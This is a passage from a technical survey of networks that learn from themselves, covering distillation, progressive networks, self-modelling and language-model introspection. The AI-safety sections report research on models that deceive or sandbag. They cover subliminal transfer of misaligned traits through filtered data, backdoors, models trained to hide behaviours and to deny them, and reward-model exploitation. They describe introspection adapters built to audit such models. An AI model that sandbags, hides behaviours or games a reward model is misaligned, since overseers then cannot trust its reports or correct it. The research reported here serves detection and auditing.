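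The distillation chains described above are safer because they keep the original images or text as inputs, with the teacher only replacing or supplementing the labels, and because they mostly use soft targets instead of sampled outputs. If a teacher gives a class a probability of 1%, a soft target passes on exactly that number, while 100 sampled answers may not include the class at all. Mandal and colleagues raise collapse as an objection to their own method. They reply that soft targets carry more information than labels and that born-again networks and similar methods have usually improved their students.

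In the kernel example, which involves no sampling, the real pattern shrank to 35% of its original size after ten fits, even with soft targets. Including the original labels in the targets limits the shrinkage. If the targets are 55% labels and 45% predictions from the previous fit, the proportions used in q0, the two components settle at 83% and 35% of their original size, however many rounds follow.

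### Subliminal learning

Students can also copy unintended habits from their teachers. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, some students began their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text...", although only the teacher had a text in its prompt. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss solved the problem.

That habit was easy to see in the teacher's outputs, but a trait can also pass to a student through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.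 Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then had it produce lists of numbers and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on these lists gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while control students did so less than 1% of the time. Training a student on the misaligned model's correct, harmless-looking solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect.

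The trait usually did not pass between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 nano to a Qwen model. A model also did not acquire it from reading the same lists in its prompt. Both results are evidence against the idea that the numbers contain a hidden message about owls that any capable reader could find.

A theorem in the same paper explains why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and training moves the teacher a small distance to $\theta_0 + \delta$. For any input, the teacher's output changes by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output depends on the weights. The student now takes a gradient step to match the teacher's output on that input. With a squared-error loss and step size $\eta$, its weights change by

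$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

For any input, the student therefore moves in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, but never away from it. If $\delta$ came from a gradient step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step also increases the student's preference for owls or leaves it unchanged. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the difference between their outputs is no longer $J\delta$, and the argument fails.

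A model with two weights shows the effect. Its preference for owls is $w_1$ and its number output is $w_1 + w_2$, with both weights starting at 0. Training sets the teacher's $w_1$ to 1, which also changes its number output to 1. A student with the same starting weights then learns only to output the number 1. This raises both of its weights equally, to 0.5, so the student acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls without any training on preferences.

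Cloud and colleagues showed the same effect with a digit classifier. They gave the teacher three extra outputs that played no part in its training on MNIST. A student with the same starting weights was trained only to match those extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified more than half of the test digits correctly. In Hinton's experiment with the missing 3s, any student could use the information about the 3 in the teacher's probabilities, whereas here only a student that shared the teacher's starting weights could use the information in the extra outputs.

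Developers who filter a model's outputs and use them to fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model may therefore remove every visible sign of a bad trait and still pass the trait on. The theorem does not predict this hidden transfer for born-again networks, because they start from new random weights.

The theorem covers a single small step on the teacher's full output, while the language-model experiments used many steps on sampled text. Two 2025 papers looked for the mechanism in the language-model case. Zur and colleagues proposed that certain number tokens are tied to certain animal tokens in the model's output layer, so that raising the probability of one raises that of the other. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer does not need such ties. It depended mostly on the few tokens in the data where teachers with different preferences would have produced different tokens, and leaving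 these out of the loss removed most of the effect. Fine-tuning a single early layer was enough to pass on a preference, but rewording the prompts usually suppressed transfer.

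## Feature maps of earlier networks as inputs

In ordinary distillation and subliminal learning, the student learns from the teacher's outputs. The teacher also computes feature maps, the values of its internal units, which contain intermediate results that do not appear in its outputs. A new network can take an earlier network's feature maps as extra inputs or learn to reproduce them.

### Progressive networks

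An agent that learns one game after another is prone to catastrophic forgetting, because fine-tuning its network on a new game changes weights that the old game needs. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, avoid this by keeping every old network and connecting each new one to it:

1. Train a network, called a column, on the first task and freeze its weights.
2. For the next task, add a new column with random weights. Each layer above the first reads the previous layer of its own column and the same layer of every old column.
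3. Train only the new column and its connections to the old ones, then freeze these too.

Layer $i$ of column $k$ computes

$$h_{k,i} = f\Big(W_{k,i}\, h_{k,i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\, h_{j,i-1}\Big)$$

where $h$ stands for feature maps, $W$ for the column's own weights and $U$ for the lateral connections from older columns. The function $f$ replaces negative values with zero. When the agent plays its second game, every frame passes through both columns. If a unit in the old column detects a moving ball, the new column can give it a large weight in $U$, or a weight near zero if the ball doesn't matter. Nothing flows from the new column to the old one, so the old skill stays exactly as it was.

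Rusu and colleagues tested the design on altered versions of Pong, on 12 Atari games after training on up to three others, and on Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes. They reported the average score during training as a percentage of a single new network's average. The table gives mean results, with medians in brackets, based on the best three of 25 runs.

| Network | Pong variants | Atari | Labyrinth |
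|---|---|---|---|
| Old network, only the output layer fine-tuned | 35 (7) | 41 (21) | 88 (85) |
| Old network, fully fine-tuned | 181 (160) | 133 (110) | 235 (112) |
| New column plus a frozen random column | 134 (131) | 96 (95) | 185 (108) |
| New column plus one trained column | 209 (169) | 132 (112) | 491 (115) |
| New column plus two trained columns | 222 (183) | 140 (111) | not tested |

The frozen random column is a useful control because it has the same structure as a trained column but contains nothing from an earlier run. Any general benefit of the larger architecture, including a regularising effect, should therefore appear with the random column too. On the Pong variants, the random column accounts for about a third of the mean gain. On Atari it gives no gain, so the benefit there comes from what the earlier network had learned. On Labyrinth, the mean gain depends on a few very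 large improvements. The median gain is only 15%, and the random column achieves about half of that.

On Atari, progressive networks with a single old column performed about as well as full fine-tuning. But progressive networks helped on eight of the 12 games, compared with five for fine-tuning, and kept the old skills.

The researchers also measured how strongly the agent's choices depended on each column. After moving from Pong to a mirrored version, the agent reused the old visual layers but had to relearn the layer that handles positions. It reused all the visual layers when moving from noisy Pong to the clean version, but had to learn some new ones when moving from clean to noisy. On Atari, transfer was worst when the new column relied entirely on old visual features and best when it added some of its own. Rusu and colleagues suggest this may be because ready-made features quickly lead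 to a mediocre strategy, after which learning stalls.

The main drawback is size. With $K$ columns of equal width, each layer above the first has $K$ weight matrices within the columns and $K(K-1)/2$ sets of lateral connections between them, so the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks. Twelve tasks, for example, need 12 matrices and 66 sets of lateral connections per layer. Running the newest column also requires running all the older ones. Rusu and colleagues found that agents used a smaller share of the features as columns were added, and suggested pruning the rest. Someone also has to tell the system which task it faces so that it can pick the right column.

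### Gates and smaller connections

*Learning without Forgetting* (2016), published in the same month, notes that networks of this kind also have many new weights to train from scratch and can do worse than fine-tuning when data are scarce.

Robotics researchers still use the design. *A Continual Learning Framework for Adaptive Control of Modular Soft Robots* (2026) keeps the original frozen columns and adds one for every new arrangement of a robot's modules. Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka (2026), in *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts*, change the lateral connections instead. They replace each matrix $U$ by

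$$g\,A B, \qquad 0 < g < 1$$

where $A$ has only a few columns and $B$ only a few rows. Between layers of 400 units, a full matrix has 160,000 weights, while with a rank of 8, for example, $A$ and $B$ together have 6,400. The gate $g$ is a single learned number that can almost shut off an unhelpful connection.

The researchers tested this on 12 simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table gives success rates, averaged over three seeds.

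| Design | All 12 tasks | Assembly | Shelf | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, low-rank connections | 97.8% | 94.0% | 91.3% | 98.9% |
| Original full connections | 77.4% | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| Separate network for each task | 90.3% | 86.0% | 90.5% | 90.7% |

The original design's low average comes from complete failure on two tasks. Kushawaha and colleagues blame the always-open connections, which pass even irrelevant features to the new column. On the other ten tasks, the original design did slightly better than separate networks.

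The size of the gated design's lead is uncertain. The first column has no earlier columns to take input from, so all three designs should perform alike on the first task. On reaching, the first task listed, they scored 96.7%, 92.3% and 87.3%. If the robot also learned reaching first, chance or differences in training produced a gap larger than the gated design's average lead over separate networks. The study also didn't test frozen random columns, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on earlier learning.

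Further tests moved the columns to other robot arms, with 10 to 50 demonstrations per task. The gated design beat a network trained from scratch at every demonstration count, but the concern about scarce data was about fine-tuning, so this comparison doesn't fully answer it. On the first task with a new arm, the old simulated tasks supplied 42% of the signal in the new column after 10 demonstrations and 25% after 50. These shares measure signal strength and don't show how much performance depends on that signal.

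Kushawaha and colleagues choose a column using a language model, which compares the instruction with a short description of each skill. On a real robot, the system completed a six-step sequence in four of five trials, always in the same order.

Freezing protects an old skill from damage but also prevents later experience from correcting it. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) discuss this further drawback in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*.

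### Features as targets

A network that learns to reproduce old features needs the earlier network only during training. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, used this to train networks that were deeper and narrower than their teachers. The student first learns to predict the teacher's middle layer from its own middle layer, then trains as a whole on labels and the teacher's outputs. The first stage minimises

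$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|h_T(x) - r(h_S(x))\big\|^2$$

where $h_T$ and $h_S$ are the two layers' feature maps for an image $x$, and $r$ is a small extra network called a regressor.

The student needs the regressor because the features of two separately trained networks, like their weights, don't line up unit by unit. If the teacher and the student have the same two edge detectors in opposite order, as in the earlier example, a picture with a vertical edge gives the features (1, 0) in the teacher and (0, 1) in the student. The squared distance between them is 2, although both networks have detected the same thing. A regressor that swaps the two values reduces it to zero:

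$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

It can also rescale features, combine several into one, or turn a narrow layer's values into those of a wider layer. The lateral matrix $U$ in a progressive network does the same. Rusu and colleagues used a slightly more elaborate version called an adapter, which multiplies the old features by a learned number to correct their scale and then compresses them.

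A regressor that connects every value in a student layer of 10 by 10 positions and 100 channels to every value in a teacher layer of 8 by 8 positions and 100 channels needs 64 million weights. Romero and colleagues instead use a convolution, which applies the same weights at every position and needs only 90,000 in this example.

On MNIST digits, a student with about 30,000 weights had an error of 1.9% with labels alone, 0.65% when it also learned from the teacher's outputs, and 0.51% when it learned from the teacher's features first. The teacher, which was 12 times as large, had an error of 0.55%. On CIFAR-10, a student with 2.5 million weights reached 91.6% accuracy, while its teacher, with nine million weights, reached 90.2%.

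Much of the benefit of feature targets for Romero and colleagues was that they made deeper networks trainable. With a fixed computing budget, the team could train networks of up to five layers on labels, seven with the teacher's outputs and 13 with its features. They describe feature targets as a form of regularisation, but ordinary regularisation would not explain that difference. Simply giving the middle layer something to predict would not explain it either, because a student whose middle layer had to predict the labels failed to learn. Residual connections, which let signals skip layers, have since made deep networks much easier to train directly, so this advantage may be smaller today.

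The FitNets teacher was a separate network. In continual learning, the target can be the same model as it was before the new task. Meinert and colleagues describe Encoder Based Lifelong Learning, which compresses the features that matter for an old task into a short code and discourages changes to that code. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L_{new} + \lambda\,\big\|E(h_{old}(x)) - E(h(x))\big\|^2$$

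where $E$ produces the code and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the code records only the first of two features, a change from (3, 1) to (3, 4) costs nothing, while a change to (1, 1) costs $4\lambda$. No regressor is necessary here because training continues from the old weights, so the units keep their places.

Weight decay contains no information about the old task, so it could not replace this penalty. Elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, is a closer alternative. It also depends on the earlier model, but uses that model's weights instead of its features.

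### Networks that predict their own activations

A network can also learn to predict its own present features, without any earlier version. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave classifiers extra outputs $\hat{a}$ that had to match the $n$ activations $a$ of chosen internal layers for the same input:

$$L = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\,\|\hat{a} - a\|^2$$

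Here $L_c$ is the classification loss, and $w_c$ and $w_s$ weight the two terms. Training can reduce the second term by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. The researchers expected that making the activations easier to predict would make the network simpler.

After removing the extra outputs, they measured simplicity in two ways. One measure was the spread of the weights in the final layer. The other was the local learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the region of good weights shrinks as the permitted loss $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. A lower coefficient means fewer weights effectively matter. For a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a disc whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the coefficient is 1. If the loss is only $w_1^2$, the second weight can vary freely, the area is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, and the coefficient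 is 1/2.

| Task | Network | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | one hidden layer of 64 to 512 units | generally lower on both measures | mostly almost unchanged |
| CIFAR-10 images | ResNet-18 with an extra hidden layer | lower on both | no improvement |
| IMDB film reviews | small text classifier | lower on both | slightly higher |

A stronger emphasis on self-prediction usually reduced complexity further. With too much emphasis, the two smallest MNIST networks failed to learn the digits properly, and their learning coefficients became unreliable.

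Simpler regularisation could explain much of this. In the MNIST and IMDB networks, the final layer directly reads the layer it has to predict. If $M$ is the matrix of weights for the extra outputs, and we ignore constant terms, the prediction is $Ma$ and its error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\|(M-I)\,a\|^2$$

Setting $M$ to the identity matrix $I$ would make the error zero by copying the activations, which requires no knowledge of how the network works. Early in training, when the weights in $M$ are small, the error is close to $\|a\|^2/n$, an ordinary penalty on large activations. Premakumar and colleagues did not compare self-prediction with such a penalty or with weight decay. A penalty on activations might not reproduce the whole effect, because smaller activations normally require larger final-layer weights to give the same class scores, and with self-prediction those weights became smaller.

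*Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a related penalty. Added units learn to predict activity, partly from earlier steps of the same run, and the loss increases when activity departs from the prediction. The paper predicts worse validation results at first and better ones later, once the penalty starts to discourage overcomplicated solutions. *SNAP-UQ* (2025) instead uses self-prediction to help estimate how uncertain a classifier's answer is. Small added modules predict the next layer's activations, and the size of their error contributes to the estimate.

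### Experiments on a network's own units

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) tests what happens when a unit stops working, which predicting activations doesn't show. In its method, self-interventional learning, the system switches off units, singly or in pairs, and measures how much its outputs change on unlabelled inputs. It then fits a predictor to the results to estimate the effects of changes it has not tried.

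Pairs matter because effects don't always add up. If $c$ is the change in output after switching off certain units, the interaction between units $i$ and $j$ is

$$J_{ij} = c_{ij} - c_i - c_j$$

Suppose two units do the same job, and removing either one has an effect of 0.01 but removing both has an effect of 0.30. Then $J$ is 0.28. If two units work only together, removing either one may have the same effect as removing both. If that effect is 0.20, $J$ is -0.20.

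The three main experiments used an artificial circuit with 24 parts. Tomaszewski knew the role of each part, but the predictor did not have this information. In the second and third experiments, the predictor was a set of decision trees outside the circuit, so the system experiments on itself only if it is defined to include both. All the measurements came from the current circuit, not from an earlier version.

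The average error on untested pairs fell from 0.034 with four tested pairs to 0.015 with 56. Choosing pairs that seemed informative worked no better than choosing at random. When Tomaszewski shuffled the results among the tested pairs, the error rose from 0.014 to 0.074, so the predictor had learned something specific about the circuit.

In the third experiment, the system had to choose which of six pairs of units could be switched off with the least damage. The table compares the predictor with a simple rule that adds the two units' separate effects. A score of 0 means the best choice and 1 the worst.

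| Type of decision | Learned predictor | Adding separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Involving units that do the same job | 0.012 | 0.329 |
| Involving units that work only together | 0.561 | 0.522 |
| Other pairs | 0.211 | 0.006 |
| All decisions | 0.261 | 0.286 |

Random choices scored 0.383. Overall, the predictor did not beat the simple rule by a statistically significant margin, because it was much better at recognising spare units but much worse on ordinary pairs. Regularisation can't explain these results, since nothing in the experiments trained the circuit itself.

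In tests on real image classifiers, the system copied vulnerable units so that the network would withstand later damage, and a predictor chose which units to copy. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, accuracy after damage was 0.55 percentage points higher with the predictor than with choosing among directly tested repairs, using the same number of trials. On CIFAR-10, the difference over 82 runs was only 0.03 points, although the predictions still agreed fairly well with the measured protection. Dropout, a standard regulariser that switches off random units during training, gave an accuracy 4.4 points higher than the learned repairs.

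## Language models trained to report what training changed in them

Some researchers have trained language models to describe what a training run changed in them. Developers often fine-tune one base model into many versions, and the new data may introduce behaviour that nobody intended or that someone deliberately hid. If a model could accurately state what it had learned, developers could find such behaviour by asking the model.

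Language models that have not been trained to report what training changed in them do so unreliably. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this better. Each training example pairs a fine-tuned model with descriptions of the behaviour it learned from fine-tuning.

### How an introspection adapter works

The method uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. LoRA leaves each weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a small addition to it:

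$$W' = W + BA$$

As in the low-rank connections for robot arms, $B$ and $A$ together contain far fewer numbers than the full matrix. The additions for all the matrices make up an adapter, which users can attach to a model and remove.

Training an introspection adapter takes these steps:

1. Write down a behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks.
2. Prompt the base model to behave that way, keep the responses that show the behaviour, and fine-tune a copy of the model on them without the prompt.
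3. Repeat this for hundreds of behaviours.
4. Attach one new adapter to each copy in turn, ask the copy a general question about its unusual characteristics, and train only the new adapter to produce the right description.

If $\Delta_i$ is the change that gave copy $i$ its behaviour, $x$ the question and $y_i$ the correct description, the new adapter $A$ minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid x)\big]$$

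where $M$ is the base model and $\oplus$ means attaching an adapter. The questions don't name the behaviour, so the adapter has to make the answer depend on $\Delta_i$. Like subliminal learning, the method relies on a shared base model, in most experiments Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The researchers built 682 fine-tuned copies:

| Kind of behaviour | Copies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | mentions tidal pools in any context |
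| Rare quirks | 100 | occasionally adds made-up times of day |
| Backdoors, which need a trigger | 100 | adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Simple decision rules | 98 | always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | downplays fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
| Harmful behaviour, often among harmless quirks | 56 | encourages unhealthy dependence |
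| Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance | 28 | answers mathematics questions correctly only with a password |

The adapter used for most of the tests below learned from the first six kinds. A second training stage was meant to reduce invented reports. The adapter described copies left out of the first stage, and another language model rated each description for accuracy. The adapter then learned from pairs of descriptions to prefer the more accurate one.

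### Tests on models trained in other ways

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests. The models were also trained not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model with an auditing tool and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals.

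In other tests, the reports were less precise. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to answer encrypted harmful requests in the same cipher, while behaving normally in plain text. A second language model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses. For seven of the nine models, at least one of five such attempts identified that the model no longer refused harmful requests, but the reports never mentioned a cipher.

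Another model had learned dozens of ways to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Across 100 questions, it reported 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter and two without it. It never stated their goal, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

The UK AI Security Institute built two sandbagging models that ten earlier detection methods could not reliably identify. An adapter that had also learned from sandbagging examples claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of its responses about these models, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that did not sandbag. The claims usually gave the wrong details, such as a password like those in the training examples. Shenoy and colleagues warn that the adapter may have reacted to an incidental feature that the two sandbagging models shared with the training copies.

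### False reports

At these rates, a single claim is weak evidence. If one model in ten were sandbagging, one such response would raise the probability that a given model was sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%. An auditor would have to compare many responses with the usual rate of false claims, and the researchers had no benign model of this size to measure that rate on. When they attached the adapter to the unmodified base model, many of the model's reports described behaviours from the training examples that it did not have.

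The adapter also seems to learn which behaviours to expect. Including the benign roles in its training reduced correct reports of certain harmful AuditBench behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%. In another experiment, two hidden behaviours appeared in 22% and 26% of reports when fine-tuning added them after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when the base model had them throughout that training. Without an adapter, they appeared in 0% of reports.

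Larger models gave better reports. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy on new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. For the largest of these models, training on seven kinds of behaviour instead of one raised this accuracy from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, accuracy rose from 1.9% with one kind to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

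Even a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the model already contains the information about its behaviour in a form close to words, and that the adapter mainly brings it out.

### Describing a difference between two sets of weights

Introspection adapters extend Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method for describing in words how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each of which kept mentioning one topic, such as basketball, but only after a secret code. They trained an adapter on 4,660 versions and tested whether it could name the topics of the other 100. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on 20 ordinary questions without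 the code.

In a second experiment, each version had learned from 100 stories about an invented news event, and a new adapter had to give the headline. The adapter scored 4.22, compared with 1.00 for asking the fine-tuned model directly. But each adapter was almost useless on the other task. Adapters trained to reveal the secret code failed in all 100 test cases for each of five models. Goel and colleagues suspect that the code is harder to report because the model would have to run its own detector backwards. They compare this to a program that stores a password only in scrambled form, so that someone reading the program can see what happens after the right password is entered but not what the password is.

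A more open-ended test gave much weaker results. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a copy of a model to describe changes that they temporarily added to its weights. The training data had about 17,000 such changes, half with a new fact and half with a new behaviour. It also included empty changes and random noise, for which the right answer was that nothing had been learned. The questions gave no hint about what a change contained. With 100 attempts per change, the trained copy found an acceptable description for 2% of new facts and 16% of new behaviours. Chen and colleagues say that earlier methods readily make up descriptions for changes that contain no information.

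A network can also read an adapter without producing any self-report. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, trained an outside network to predict what a LoRA adapter does and how well it performs from its weights alone. The main difficulty is that many pairs of matrices give the same change, because

$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

for any invertible matrix $R$. W2T first converts every pair to a standard form. Since an outsider can read a weight change, an accurate report from the changed model is not enough to show self-knowledge.

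### A definition of introspection

The short conference version of the work on introspection adapters says that the method "induces faithful introspection". The full paper is more cautious and leaves open whether the adapters produce introspection in a strict sense. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, defines introspection as "privileged, causal self-consistency", which has three parts:

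- **Self-consistency:** the model's description of its behaviour or internal workings is correct.
- **Causality:** changing the behaviour changes the description, and changing the description changes the behaviour.
- **Privileged access:** the model describes itself better than another model could with equal resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

Suppose a medical model tends to change its diagnosis to agree with the user. A self-consistent model would report this habit. A causal report would change if further training removed the habit. The model would have privileged access if a second model with the same resources could not describe the habit equally well.

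Introspection adapters achieve self-consistency for some behaviours. They also offer some evidence of causality in one direction, since implanting a behaviour makes reports of it more common. They don't establish privileged access, because no second model with equivalent training had to describe the same copies. Goel and colleagues argue that all information about a weight difference is privileged by construction. The question put to the model certainly doesn't contain that information, but W2T can still read such information from outside the model.

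### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, compared a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. They asked questions about the model's response to a prompt, such as "What would be the second character of your response?", and checked the answers by running the model on that prompt. They fine-tuned each model on examples of its own behaviour, and a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. The tests used kinds of prompt that were not in the fine-tuning data.

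| Model to predict | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage went both ways, so one model being the better predictor does not explain it. More data did not close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions of its own behaviour change when that behaviour changes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from another model, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. This supports the causal part of Li's definition, again in one direction.

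The ability was narrow. The models had trouble predicting properties of longer outputs, such as the name of a story's main character, and the training did not consistently help with other tests of self-knowledge. GPT-3.5's advantage over another model was only 0.8 percentage points.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out its answer and then a property of that answer. Llama can do this for itself, but GPT-4o cannot run Llama. Under Li's definition, however, the outsider has access to Llama's inputs and outputs, so it could read the answer. The experiment therefore shows privileged access only in a weaker sense than Li's. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that such self-simulation uses privileged access, but they reserve "introspection" for cases in which a model also represents its own internal states as such.

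*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes another objection, that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. One study found no additional advantage for self-prediction after accounting for similarity. Binder's comparison of Llama with GPT-4o can't distinguish introspection from this effect of similarity.

### Later tests of privileged access

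Some of what looks like self-knowledge in a model comes from its input. In one type of experiment, a model sees examples labelled according to its own internal activations and then labels new ones. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to simple classifiers that saw only representations of the input words, before the model's layers had processed them. In one version, the classifiers had an accuracy of 0.50, compared with 0.46 for Llama 3 70B, and 0.57, compared with 0.48 for Gemma 3 27B. The task therefore didn't require access to the model's internal states.

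*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether a record of a model's past behaviour is more useful to that model than to another model. When models read their own measured history, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.19. An outside model given the same history reached 0.28, so the models had no advantage in reading their own records.

Other results support privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. This was also true for Gemma 3, which does not write out its reasoning first, so access to a private reasoning text can't explain the whole advantage. But models from other families are less similar to the model being explained, so similarity could still explain the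 advantage.

### Introspective coupling

A further problem is that training a model to explain itself may change the behaviour that the explanations describe. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that explanations can keep up with such changes even if the training labels stay fixed.

They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, and asked whether its answer would change without the hint. The correct explanations came from the original model $M_0$. The training loss was

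$$L = L_{expl} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p_{M_0} \,\|\, p_M)$$

The first term trains the model to reproduce those explanations, and the second keeps its ordinary answers close to the original ones, though some still change. Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B in both cases. The trained model would still report that removing the hint changes the answer if it had memorised the explanation, but would report no change if it were describing its current behaviour.

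Guo and colleagues looked at cases like this, where the correct explanations for the old and new behaviour differed. Of the trained model's explanations that fitted only one of the two behaviours, 79% fitted the new one. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of stories told from different points of view, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. The researchers call this match between explanations and new behaviour introspective coupling.

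Removing the second term from the loss eliminated coupling, because the model's behaviour moved too far from the labels. To find out how much agreement coupling requires, the researchers regenerated the labels at every step and made a fixed share of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels matched the model's current behaviour, but at 60% the explanations broke down.

This threshold is not universal. Explanations from a Llama model agreed with those for the original Qwen model on only 53% of examples. When Qwen trained entirely on the Llama explanations, it still explained itself better than it explained Llama, though its accuracy about itself was lower, at 69% instead of 88%. Another model's consistent mistakes may do less damage than random ones. Guo and colleagues also found evidence against their hypothesis when they varied the learning rate, and they call their account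 incomplete.

The experiments support all but one direction of Li's definition. They did not test whether training a model to give a different explanation would change its behaviour. The explanations were mostly correct, and they changed when the behaviour changed. In one experiment, the model learned answers to nonsense questions without seeing any explanations for them, and still explained 90.5% of those answers correctly. Replacing internal activations with those from another question usually shifted the answer and the explanation together, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model without coupling.

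To test privileged access, they trained a second copy of the original Qwen on the first trained model's answers and explanations. The second copy explained the first model correctly in 78.5% of cases, compared with about 88% for the first model itself. The two had the same design and starting weights, so this test controls for similarity better than the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o. It doesn't fully answer the objection, since the first model is still more similar to itself than the second copy is.

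Each model in the study was trained and tested on a single type of question. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) caution in *Would this change your answer?* that success with planted hints can overstate general ability. They cite a method that gained 35 percentage points on hint questions but only two on a broader set. Their own training data came from experiments on behaviour found mostly in real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but only once when they were called "a" and "b". Training on many such experiments improved predictions for new prompts and for hint questions, which were not part of the training.

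### Correct reports with the wrong cause

A report can be correct without depending on what it describes. A guess at the outdoor temperature based on the calendar is usually close, but it won't change on an unusually cold day in July. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this causal bypass and tests for it by training models to report the activity of one of their own units.

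After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely followed the unit's natural activity on new text. But when the researchers replaced that activity with a different value while the model ran, reports for units in late layers mostly did not follow the new value, so the model must have inferred the natural activity from other signals. Training on examples with such replacements largely fixed this and also improved reports of natural activity, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill carried over to new positions in a text, but not to units or layers absent from the training.

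Introspection adapters could have the same weakness. Fine-tuning may leave side effects that tend to accompany a kind of behaviour, and an adapter could learn to recognise these instead of the behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing obvious clues from the fine-tuning data, for instance by rewriting answers that stated a decision rule outright. A stronger test would be to change the behaviour, leave the side effects in place, and check whether the report changes.

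## Networks that read and rewrite their own weights

The language models in the previous section learned to describe changes that an ordinary training program had made to their weights. Some networks can change their own weights while they process data. They fit the strict definition of self-reference because the weights that do the reading are also the ones that change, whereas a learned optimiser trains a separate network.

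### The introspective networks of 1992 and 1993

Jürgen Schmidhuber described the first such design in a 1992 technical report and in several papers the following year, and called it both "introspective" and "self-referential". Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, started from an ordinary recurrent network and added four features:

- Special input units receive the errors of the network's latest outputs.
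- Every connection has a binary address. A network with 1,000 connections needs ten digits, which give 1,024 addresses.
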